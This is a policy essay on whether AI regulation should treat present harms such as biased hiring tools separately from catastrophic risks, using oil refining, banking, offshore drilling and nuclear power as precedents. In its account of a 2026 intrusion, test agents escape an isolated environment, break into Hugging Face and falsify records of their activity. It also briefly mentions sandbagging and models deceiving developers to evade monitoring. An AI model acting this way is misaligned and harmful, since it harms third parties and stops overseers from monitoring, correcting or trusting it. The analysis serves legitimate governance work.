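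Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements have limits. An agreement may break down when AI changes and each side's reasons start to support different policies. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on words alone. Almost everyone can endorse "responsible AI development", but a certification scheme has to specify the tests. If there is money for only one more test, people concerned about bias and people concerned about loss of control will probably choose different ones.

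Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, propose resilience as a policy that people with different forecasts can support. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and is sceptical of predictions about uncontrollable superintelligence. But they recognise that others disagree and nobody can settle the matter yet. They therefore want governments to get better at dealing with unexpected developments, through measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would be useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. They think drastic restrictions would do serious damage if AI turned out to be ordinary, partly because restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few hands and create single points of failure.

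But resilience mostly means limiting damage and recovering from it, and recovery from extinction is impossible. Resilience fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative route well, because society collapses on that route only after it has lost the ability to absorb shocks. It helps much less against the decisive route, where the first serious failure may leave no chance to recover. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of loss of control can support everything on Narayanan and Kapoor's list and still think it isn't enough without limits on what companies may build.

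### Six shared instruments

The most practical way to test the four arguments is to examine what particular regulatory instruments would do. The table compares how each would apply to a hiring tool that discriminates against women and to a frontier model that could help an attacker or evade its developer's control. The entries are illustrative and do not describe any one country's law.

| Instrument | Biased hiring tool | Dangerous frontier model |
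|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Brings together cases that look like bad luck individually, so that officials can see a pattern | Warns officials of an escape, a theft or a near miss before anyone suffers large-scale harm |
| Independent audit | Compares rejection rates for similar men and women | Checks the developer's safety claims and the security of its test environment |
| Documentation | Helps rejected applicants prove how the tool reached its decisions | Helps investigators reconstruct what the model did and who approved it |
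| Whistleblower protection | Allows staff to reveal that a company knew about the bias | Allows staff to reveal dangers in a model that no outsider has seen |
| Testing before release | Tries the tool on sample applications | Looks for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards |
| Power to withdraw a system | Stops further unfair rejections | Stops the danger only if the developer still controls every copy |

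Most of these help regulators find out what companies know, and they work well for both kinds of risk because the regulator starts out knowing less than the company in each case. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of incident reports on high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools, and early warning is at least as valuable for frontier models. The same penalties can also enforce the duty to report in both cases. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies that break the EU's reporting rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities may restrict or withdraw their products.

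The contents of the instruments transfer less well between the two kinds of risk. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming for offensive output can also reveal whether a model is easy to manipulate or contains dangerous information, so testing for present harms and testing for catastrophic risks overlap a good deal here. But the best evidence that a hiring tool is biased is a statistical comparison across many applicants, most of whom would notice nothing wrong with their own case. An auditor who is excellent at red teaming could be useless at this kind of statistical work, and vice versa.

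Of the six, withdrawal differs most between present harms and catastrophic risks. An employer can stop using a hiring tool and reconsider the rejected applications, and the law can make it pay compensation. Liability is much less useful after a catastrophe. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, as Meta did with the model in the MIT experiment, a regulator can't get the copies back.

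### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 belonged to both categories, because it harmed a company and was evidence about loss of control. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could perform cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to get information that would help them with the test. No human had told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

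About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. Some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and on a more powerful internal model that was mainly responsible.

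How much this reveals about loss of control depends on the details. The agents got around their developer's restrictions, as people who worry about loss of control predict. But OpenAI had set them a hacking task with the usual safeguards off, and their escape would be less alarming if the test environment was badly built. Arnold and Llerena list facts that investigators would need, including how strong the isolation was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

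Incident reporting should have been the easiest of the six instruments to apply. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made it compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers that share the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

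Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably met the first two conditions of this fourth category, and that the last would be the hardest to meet. The falsified records strengthen the case for deception, but they don't show how much closer the world is to a catastrophe. A developer usually can't determine this without a thorough investigation, and a report is meant to help officials decide whether to start one.

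In Europe, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. It is unclear whether it had to. Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding.

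A second difficulty was that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the internal model was not for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act. In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

Legislators wrote the European definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as hiring tools, and its problems arose because they did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It works tolerably for hiring tools, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights. It works less well for loss of control, where the most useful reports concern events that have not yet hurt anyone. LawAI recommends that California instead list observable events, such as a model getting around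 its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and require a report whether or not harm follows. A joint statute could include such a list, but only as a separate one for frontier models.

The other instruments would have had mixed results:

- **Testing before release** was what OpenAI was doing when the intrusion happened. A duty to test needs to come with rules on how to test securely. It also needs to cover models that a company intends only for its own use.
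- **Withdrawal** would have achieved little if it meant taking a product off the market, since the internal model had never been on it. Officials would have needed the power to stop a company from running a model internally.
- **Independent auditors** could have examined the test environment beforehand and, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, established the facts afterwards.
- **Documentation** would have helped the auditors, provided that OpenAI kept records the agents could not alter.
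- **Whistleblower protection** did not face a real test, because OpenAI disclosed its role itself. It would matter more for an incident that a company tried to hide.

Ordinary computer-crime law might also apply, since Hugging Face was broken into. LawAI sees a reasonable argument for using the main American hacking statute, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no human chose the target.

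Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* proposes that joint rules should instead "follow the harm". The author, a legal scholar, compares the intrusion with the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after heavy use of a role-playing chatbot. Google and the chatbot's maker, Character.ai, agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit. The two technologies have little in common, so the author suggests that legislators start from the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, then assign duties to every organisation involved. Both cases would come under safety, which the author defines to include psychological and security harms.

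This is a sensible way to stop companies from avoiding a duty because of the kind of technology their product uses. It is less suited to warning signs. If OpenAI's agents had escaped from the test environment and then failed to break into anything, there would have been no victim and hardly any harm, but the AI Office would still have needed to know almost as much about how they got out.

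## Where do the two kinds of risk need different rules?

A statute that covers both present harms and catastrophic risks may have to impose different duties for each. The five differences that matter most in drafting those duties are whether officials can learn from repeated cases, whether anyone can undo the damage, who controls the risk, what predicts it, and what officials need to know and keep secret. One regulator could still enforce both sets of duties.

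### Five differences that matter to a rule-maker

Present harms recur, so regulators can learn from them. A large employer's hiring tool may make thousands of decisions a year, and if a rule against bias is too weak, officials can learn this from audits and complaints, then tighten the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety practices in older high-risk industries developed this way, through accidents. Regulators may not be able to learn about catastrophic risks this way, because the first accident could be global or irreversible. They then have to rely on tests instead of experience, and a capable model might hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Near misses like the Hugging Face intrusion help, but officials can't count on one happening before every disaster.

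To decide where the rules should differ, a rule-maker has to ask whether a harm can be reversed and whether society could still correct the rule after the first failure. An employer can often fix a hiring tool's mistakes, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. The second question is needed because some present harms, such as the death of a chatbot user, are irreversible too.

Different organisations often control the two kinds of risk. An employer decides whether to use a hiring tool, which records to give it and whether a person checks the results, so many of the duties belong with the employer. The most worrying properties of a frontier model may arise during training, which the developer controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that users have little ability to detect these properties or deal with them. It makes little sense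 to put users in charge of preventing a model from blackmailing or defrauding them. This division is only approximate, because developers can also introduce bias, and catastrophic risks can also come from users, such as terrorists who misuse a model.

How an AI system is used usually predicts present harms better than how capable it is. A crude program that screens job applicants can do more damage than an advanced one that suggests recipes. For catastrophic risk, capability is the better predictor, because a model that can't help anyone design a pathogen poses no risk of that kind, whoever uses it.

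Rules based on use can also reach much further than their drafters intend. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI decisions with a material effect on people's access to things like jobs and banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of the bill, think an employer might have had to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Courts might have read the bill more narrowly. On either reading, officials would have learned very little from employers' assessments about whether a frontier model deceives its developer.

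Finally, bias cases need statisticians and employment lawyers, while catastrophic risks need specialists in frontier models, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Publicity generally helps in bias cases, since applicants can't challenge a decision they don't know about, but it can be dangerous when dealing with catastrophic risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law describing the algorithms that companies must guard most closely might itself reveal secrets to foreign adversaries. A regulator that handled both kinds of risk would need to be open about some of its work and very secretive about the rest.

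### What if a company cannot pay for the harm?

The law can make a company pay for harm after it occurs, which is liability, or impose duties before any harm, such as testing or licensing, which are advance rules. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** If companies understand a risk better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies.
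- **Ability to pay.** A company has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** A company also has too little reason to prevent harm if the victims probably won't sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with the cases that people bring, whereas advance rules cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, but that activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment generally need direct constraints as well.

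A made-up example shows how much the ability to pay can matter. A company worth $10 billion causes 1,000 harms a year, each doing $1 million of damage. It also creates a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage.

| | Ordinary harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion |
| Most the company could pay | The full amount | $10 billion |
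| Expected payments per year | $1 billion | 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million |

The two risks carry the same expected harm to society, but the company expects to pay only a hundredth as much for the catastrophe. Suppose it could halve either risk by spending $100 million a year. It would spend the money to halve the ordinary harms, because that would save it $500 million. It would not spend the money to halve the chance of catastrophe, because that would save it only $5 million, even though it would also spare society $500 million of expected harm. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the company would still expect to pay only $10 million a year. Once the damage exceeds the company's value, liability gives it no extra reason to care how severe the disaster would be.

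The example makes several assumptions. The company is liable for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, and every victim sues and wins. It pays for ordinary harms out of its revenue, so its value stays at $10 billion. Its shareholders can lose the company but not their other property. The company is also risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million.

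Risk neutrality is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Executives don't want to lose their company, and in the worst cases they could die with everyone else, so they have reasons for caution that the table doesn't include. The assumption about lawsuits makes liability for present harms look more effective than it is. If only one victim in ten sued, the company would expect to pay $100 million for the ordinary harms, and liability would be too weak for those harms too. This could easily happen with hiring tools, because many applicants never learn that software rejected them. Courts would have even more trouble with cumulative effects, since it is unclear who could sue over a slow decline in public trust, or whom they would sue.

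One reply is to make insurance compulsory. If an insurer sold full cover at a fair price, the premium would be $1 billion a year, and a company that could lower it by taking precautions would have the right incentive to do so. But the insurer would need access to $1 trillion. If insurers would cover only $100 billion, the fair premium would be $100 million, which is much better than $10 million but still only a tenth of the expected harm. Insurers would also have to judge how safe each company was, without any past catastrophes to learn from.

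Another reply is punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. These are useless after a catastrophe, because the company has nothing left to pay them with. Courts could instead award them for smaller incidents with the same causes. If one such incident happened each year on average, an extra $1 billion each time would make the company's expected payments equal the expected harm. If one happened only every fifty years, the extra amount would have to be $50 billion, five times what the company owns. To set the amount, courts would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is what people disagree about most.

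The calculation looks better for very large companies. Several technology companies are worth more than $1 trillion, so any one of them could in theory pay for the whole catastrophe. But much of that value consists of expected future profits, which might disappear in the disaster, and no payment can compensate the dead.

All but one of Shavell's factors therefore support advance rules for catastrophic risk. The exception is that developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining regulation and liability is generally best when regulators know too little and companies may escape paying for harm. For AI, this could mean compulsory tests for dangerous abilities before release, with liability for any harm the tests failed to anticipate.

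### The case for separate frontier rules

AI developers helped make the early case for separate rules. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) treated frontier models as a distinct risk to public safety and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and ways to enforce them. The contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as at universities and research institutes. The company affiliations may concern readers who suspect that large companies want regulation to protect them from competitors.

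The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, gave an economic reason for regulation similar to Shavell's. AI developers compete on performance and do not bear most of the harm their systems cause society, so they invest too little in safety. He was especially worried about "algorithmic black swans", a phrase based on the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. One of Kolt's examples is an AI system assigned to save energy at water treatment plants, which might do so by cutting off their power.

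Kolt found that American and European proposals had three main gaps: general-purpose systems, the spread and misuse of AI, and damage to social and political institutions. He proposed five principles:

1. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm.
2. They should use a varied set of measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.
3. The measures should be able to grow with the problem.
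4. Regulators should keep trying out new measures and evaluating them.
5. When they weigh costs and benefits, they should give more weight to the worst outcomes.

The second principle is a good argument against relying on one law for everything, since a drafting error or a hostile court could then disable all the protections at once. But Kolt's argument doesn't support a law limited to frontier models either. His examples include political polarisation and crop failures caused by farming software, and less advanced systems might cause either. A law with a fixed list of catastrophes could also miss the unexpected events that worry him.

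In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that scrutiny was most urgent for the few most powerful systems, and that small, predictable models and low-risk academic research should be spared. They asked governments to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. They gave two reasons for this approach. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but cannot reliably rule one out, and governments may not be able to build enough expertise quickly.

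Some of the rules Bengio and colleagues proposed would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. For exceptionally capable systems, they said governments must be ready to license development, halt it, and require security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. Most of these measures would be unreasonable for a small company that sells CV-sorting software. Yet they also called for work on discrimination and misinformation, and insisted that present and emerging risks were not a question of "either/or". One can agree that both kinds of risk need attention and still want quite different duties for each.

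### Regulating companies instead of models

A separate law must still define whom it covers. Many proposals use a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines how this can become a poor guide as training methods change.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies instead. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

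Rules that cover the whole company would also address dangers that don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons working with a weaker model that has some.

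Company-based rules would also avoid the awkward question of when a model counts as new. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide which of these changes requires a new safety report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report regularly on whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and disclose risky decisions between those reports.

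Another option is to apply the law to any model that shows a dangerous property. This seems more direct, but it would give developers a reason not to look for them. A spending test doesn't have this flaw. It would presumably also have covered the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, even though that model was unreleased.

### Objections to separate rules

An obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, fairly convincingly, that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion by so few prominent companies would be easy to spot.

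Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less confident about dangerous models behind the frontier. As dangerous capabilities spread, a company that spends far less than $1 billion might produce a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or somebody might strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, as the MIT researchers did for about $200. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but concede that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. If dangerous capabilities spread quickly, the law would miss some of the catastrophic risks it was supposed to prevent.

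The proposal also leaves out specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces. Other laws would have to cover these, and there would be disputes over which law applies. If an employer builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and it rejects women unfairly, the frontier regulator may treat this as an employment case, while the employment regulator may attribute it to a fault in the model.

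Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a narrow scope partly because they fear that a broader law would draw resources away from the most serious risks. Legislators and regulators have limited time and technical skill, and each extra company or product that a law covers uses some of both. A joint law might also drift from its purpose, since an agency under pressure to show results could concentrate on whatever produced the most countable cases.

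Separate agencies would protect each purpose better, but they wouldn't increase the number of experts. An agency that handles AI discrimination and one that oversees frontier models would both need people who understand large models, and they would compete for them with each other and with companies that pay far more. The concern that a single agency would dilute its attention to each purpose is therefore a better argument for separate duties and budgets than for separate technical staff.

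### Lists that leave each other out

Some AI companies already separate the two kinds of risk by limiting what their safety frameworks cover. These frameworks are policies for managing catastrophic risks from a company's own models, and twelve companies published them after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's framework in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. That version covered only disasters that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. The disasters also had to be huge, such as ones that kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta's 2025 framework similarly required the outcome to be "net new", which roughly means that people could not already bring it about without advanced AI.

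These conditions keep a framework focused on the dangers AI adds. They also exclude most present harms, because employers discriminated and criminals committed fraud long before AI. Kasirzadeh objects that they exclude some routes to catastrophe too. Several models that are safe separately might be dangerous together, or an AI arms race might contribute to a war that no model directly caused.

Even for catastrophic risks, the frameworks are limited. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria, adapting a method that one of them had helped develop. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies concentrated on categories they had defined in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. The scores measure written commitments rather than practice, so they could overstate or understate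 how well companies manage risk.

Three US states now have laws on the frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), so a company's choice of scope matters more than it would if the frameworks were purely voluntary.

Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *ASTRA*, a classification of AI risks in India. It comes from a group led by Ashoka University and is not government policy. They grouped reported cases and other concrete examples, mainly from education and lending, into 37 classes. One is caste bias, which can occur when a lender trains a credit model mostly on upper-caste customers' histories. They explicitly exclude "existential or catastrophic risks", including the possibility that a superintelligent system escapes human control, as speculative in India's current circumstances.

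Meta's test gives more weight to outcomes that people could not produce before, whereas *ASTRA* gives more weight to problems already visible in systems people use. The table compares *ASTRA* with Anthropic's first framework. The Anthropic column is an interpretation based on Kasirzadeh's account.

| Risk | Anthropic's first framework | *ASTRA* |
|---|---|---|
| Caste bias in lending | Excluded | Included |
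| A model gives instructions for a biological weapon | Included | Included |
| An AI system escapes human control | Included | Excluded |
| Job losses across the whole economy | Excluded | Excluded |
| Decline in human thinking skills over decades | Excluded | Excluded |

The second row shows that the separation is incomplete. *ASTRA* excludes catastrophic risks, yet it has a class for dangerous capabilities. Its example is a model that gives non-experts step-by-step instructions for making harmful biological compounds.

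The last two rows are more worrying, because a government that adopted both lists would still have no entry for either risk. *ASTRA* includes some local cases of job loss and over-reliance on AI, but not the versions that affect a whole economy or take decades. This is partly because it counts a problem as a safety risk only if a new version of the AI system could conceivably fix it. A better model won't stop employers from replacing workers, and might encourage them to. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the wider social risks, including job disruption and cognitive decline, as "some of the most existential threats posed by AI", but leave them out because they see no purely technical solution.

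*Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that the technical literature and company-led work on AI risk focus on other dangers and neglect mental health and the loss of skills. The paper itself leaves out socioeconomic and environmental risks, but says it does not mean to play them down.

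## How have other industries regulated everyday and catastrophic risk?

Oil refineries, banks, offshore rigs and nuclear power stations all cause frequent small harms and occasional disasters. Their regulators have dealt with both for decades, and after the worst failures official inquiries explained what had gone wrong. These cases mostly concern the use of a single regulator and a single method of assessing risk, and they provide little evidence about a single statute.

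### Oil refining

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, while faulty instruments failed to show how full it was. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. Fifteen people died, all of them in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and 180 others were injured.

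The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery's injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. But the number of times a year that material escaped from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked both figures but used the injury rate to manage the refinery. Its executives decided against intervening further because injury rates had improved. Eight days before the explosion, the site's business plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months.

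At the CSB's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. It found that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable at all five of its American refineries, and that other companies also used injury rates this way.

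A drop in minor accidents is weak evidence that explosions have become less likely, because the two have different immediate causes. Training and protective equipment prevent falls, but they don't stop pipes corroding or repair broken alarms. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion. Its managers halve the injuries but neglect the pipes and alarms, and the chance of an explosion rises to 5%. In most years the only visible change is that injuries have fallen by half. Even a decade without an explosion would be weak evidence that the risk hadn't risen, because the refinery had a 90% chance of that before the neglect and still has a 60% chance afterwards.

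Incentives made this worse at Texas City. Managers completed 95% of their process safety tasks on time in 2002 but 79% in 2004, and the manager in charge of process safety said the rate had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses. Consultants who surveyed the site found that managers watched individual injuries closely because these counted against them. Managers could more easily put off spending on equipment, since the consequences might come when someone else was in charge.

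The government made a similar mistake, and having two regulators did not help much because neither looked closely. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversaw process safety to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency oversaw it to protect the public. OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates. It had known this was a problem since 1989, when an explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people in an industry with a lower injury rate than the rest of manufacturing. In 1990 it promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account. Yet from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA carried out no planned inspections of the most thorough kind at oil refineries. The Environmental Protection Agency had never audited Texas City under its own accident-prevention rule, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major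 changes in process safety* (2007).

OSHA also had too few qualified inspectors. One of its officials told the CSB that the agency's only fully trained and experienced team for these inspections had three or four people. The CSB called on OSHA to identify the plants at greatest risk of a catastrophe, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

The industry did change what it measured. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard with four tiers of process safety indicators, two for national public reporting and two for use within each plant. All but one of the CSB's 26 recommendations were closed by March 2025, according to its *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. In the remaining one, the CSB asked OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff changes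 and budget cuts.

An AI regulator would repeat BP's mistake if it took a fall in complaints about hiring tools as evidence that frontier models were safe. A developer could make the same mistake with a single model, since a drop in offensive answers is very weak evidence that the model would not evade the developer's control.

### Finance

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had two jobs that roughly correspond to regulating present AI harms and catastrophic AI risks. Conduct regulation covers how firms treat customers, such as whether an adviser sells someone an unsuitable pension. Prudential regulation covers whether firms have enough capital and cash to survive losses. Hoban pointed out in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury Mark Hoban MP* that the FSA was responsible for everything from the soundness of the largest banks to the conduct of some 25,000 financial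 intermediaries.

In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), published by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), acknowledges the regulator's own part in this. The FSA had assumed that prudential risks mattered less than making sure banks were "treating customers fairly". Its senior managers had deliberately made liquidity, meaning whether a bank has the cash to repay people who want their money back, a low priority. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, thought that a regulator responsible for both prudential risks and the treatment of customers risked neglecting the prudential side whenever markets seemed calm. According to City A.M.'s *RBS report*, only six people were supervising RBS in August 2007, compared with 23 when the FSA published its findings.

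A press statement reproduced in Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS* said that the FSA had been "too focused on conduct regulation". BBC's *Abdication at the Royal Bank* adds that the FSA had reviewed its liquidity rules as early as 2003 and found them inadequate, but did not begin to reform them until 2007.

Attention to everyday harms seems to have crowded out catastrophic risk here, but there were other causes. The international capital rules of the time were far too weak. Under the standards that replaced them, a bank like RBS would need capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets in normal times, and the FSA estimated that RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007. Politicians also wanted light regulation. In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the agency used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to comparable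 banks. A purely prudential regulator under the same rules and political pressure might also have missed the danger.

The FSA did not prevent misconduct either, even though it put more emphasis on conduct than on its other job. During the same years, banks sold millions of payment protection policies to borrowers who did not need them or could not claim on them, and they later paid more than £38 billion in compensation.

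The government decided to split the FSA in two (HR Magazine, *FSA report blames culture of poor decisions for failure of RBS*), and the change took effect in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising banks' soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising their conduct. Turner expected a purely prudential regulator to stay focused on soundness even when everyone else thought the risks were low. The two jobs can still conflict, for example if a large fine for mistreating customers would bring down a bank. The law therefore lets the prudential regulator block some actions by the conduct regulator that would threaten financial stability.

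Parliament also gave legal powers to a third body, the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England, which watches the financial system as a whole. The committee was needed because banks can endanger each other even when each acts prudently. If house prices fall and every bank sells property loans to protect itself, the sales push prices down further and all the banks lose. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time can easily miss this. Before the crisis, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA shared the job of assessing such risks, but Hoban said that no one took responsibility. He was a minister criticising his political opponents' design, but few people have defended it since. The cumulative effects of AI could likewise go unassessed because no regulator takes responsibility for them, which is Kasirzadeh's risk fragmentation problem.

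Other countries' experience gives only mixed support for separating prudential from conduct regulation. Australia separated them in 1998, and none of its large banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The Netherlands did so in 2002, but its government still had to nationalise the Dutch business of ABN AMRO, a bank that RBS and two partners had just bought. The Treasury Committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* put more weight on how regulators work than on how they are divided. The committee's chairman said there was no substitute for judgement, and contrasted this with the FSA's "failed culture of box-ticking". He saw encouraging early signs in the new prudential regulator, but he was speaking in 2012, before it had formally opened.

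### Offshore drilling

The US Minerals Management Service had conflicting missions. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government, and regulated the safety of their drilling. Strict safety rules could delay the drilling that brought in the money.

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. In January 2011 a national commission appointed by President Obama reported on the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling. It found that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency, and that its budget and technical knowledge had not kept pace as companies drilled in deeper water. Shortly before the blowout, the crew had misread a pressure test that should have shown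 them the well was not sealed. The agency's rules did not require that test or explain how to conduct it.

The commission's account of the rig's safety record also recalls Texas City. The rig had gone seven years without an accident that cost a worker time off, and managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day partly to celebrate that record.

The Interior Department broke up the agency between 2010 and 2011. One new bureau leased the seabed, another enforced safety and environmental rules, and a separate office collected the revenue. The split removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it didn't produce a capable safety regulator by itself. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau had still not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

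The Minerals Management Service's record supports keeping safety regulation separate from raising revenue, though it is often cited as an argument for specialised regulators. Its safety work competed with revenue, and an agency that regulated only catastrophic blowouts would have faced the same pressure if it had also sold the leases. Britain dealt with a similar conflict after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The government moved offshore safety from its energy department, which also promoted the industry, to the Health and Safety Executive. The Executive was already responsible for everyday accidents in ordinary workplaces, so the move put everyday and catastrophic risks under one regulator. A ministry that tried to attract AI companies and also decided whether their models were safe to release would face a similar conflict.

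### Nuclear power

The United States had separated promotion from regulation in nuclear power much earlier. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC handles both routine radiation exposure and the risk of a severe accident, but it uses different numbers for each. The binding dose limits in the table come from rules the NRC revised in 1991. The two health goals come from a 1986 policy statement, and the NRC later adopted the last two figures as more practical benchmarks.

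| What the NRC wants to limit | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Routine dose to a member of the public from a licensed site | 1 millisievert a year, about a third of what an average American gets from natural sources | Binding limit |
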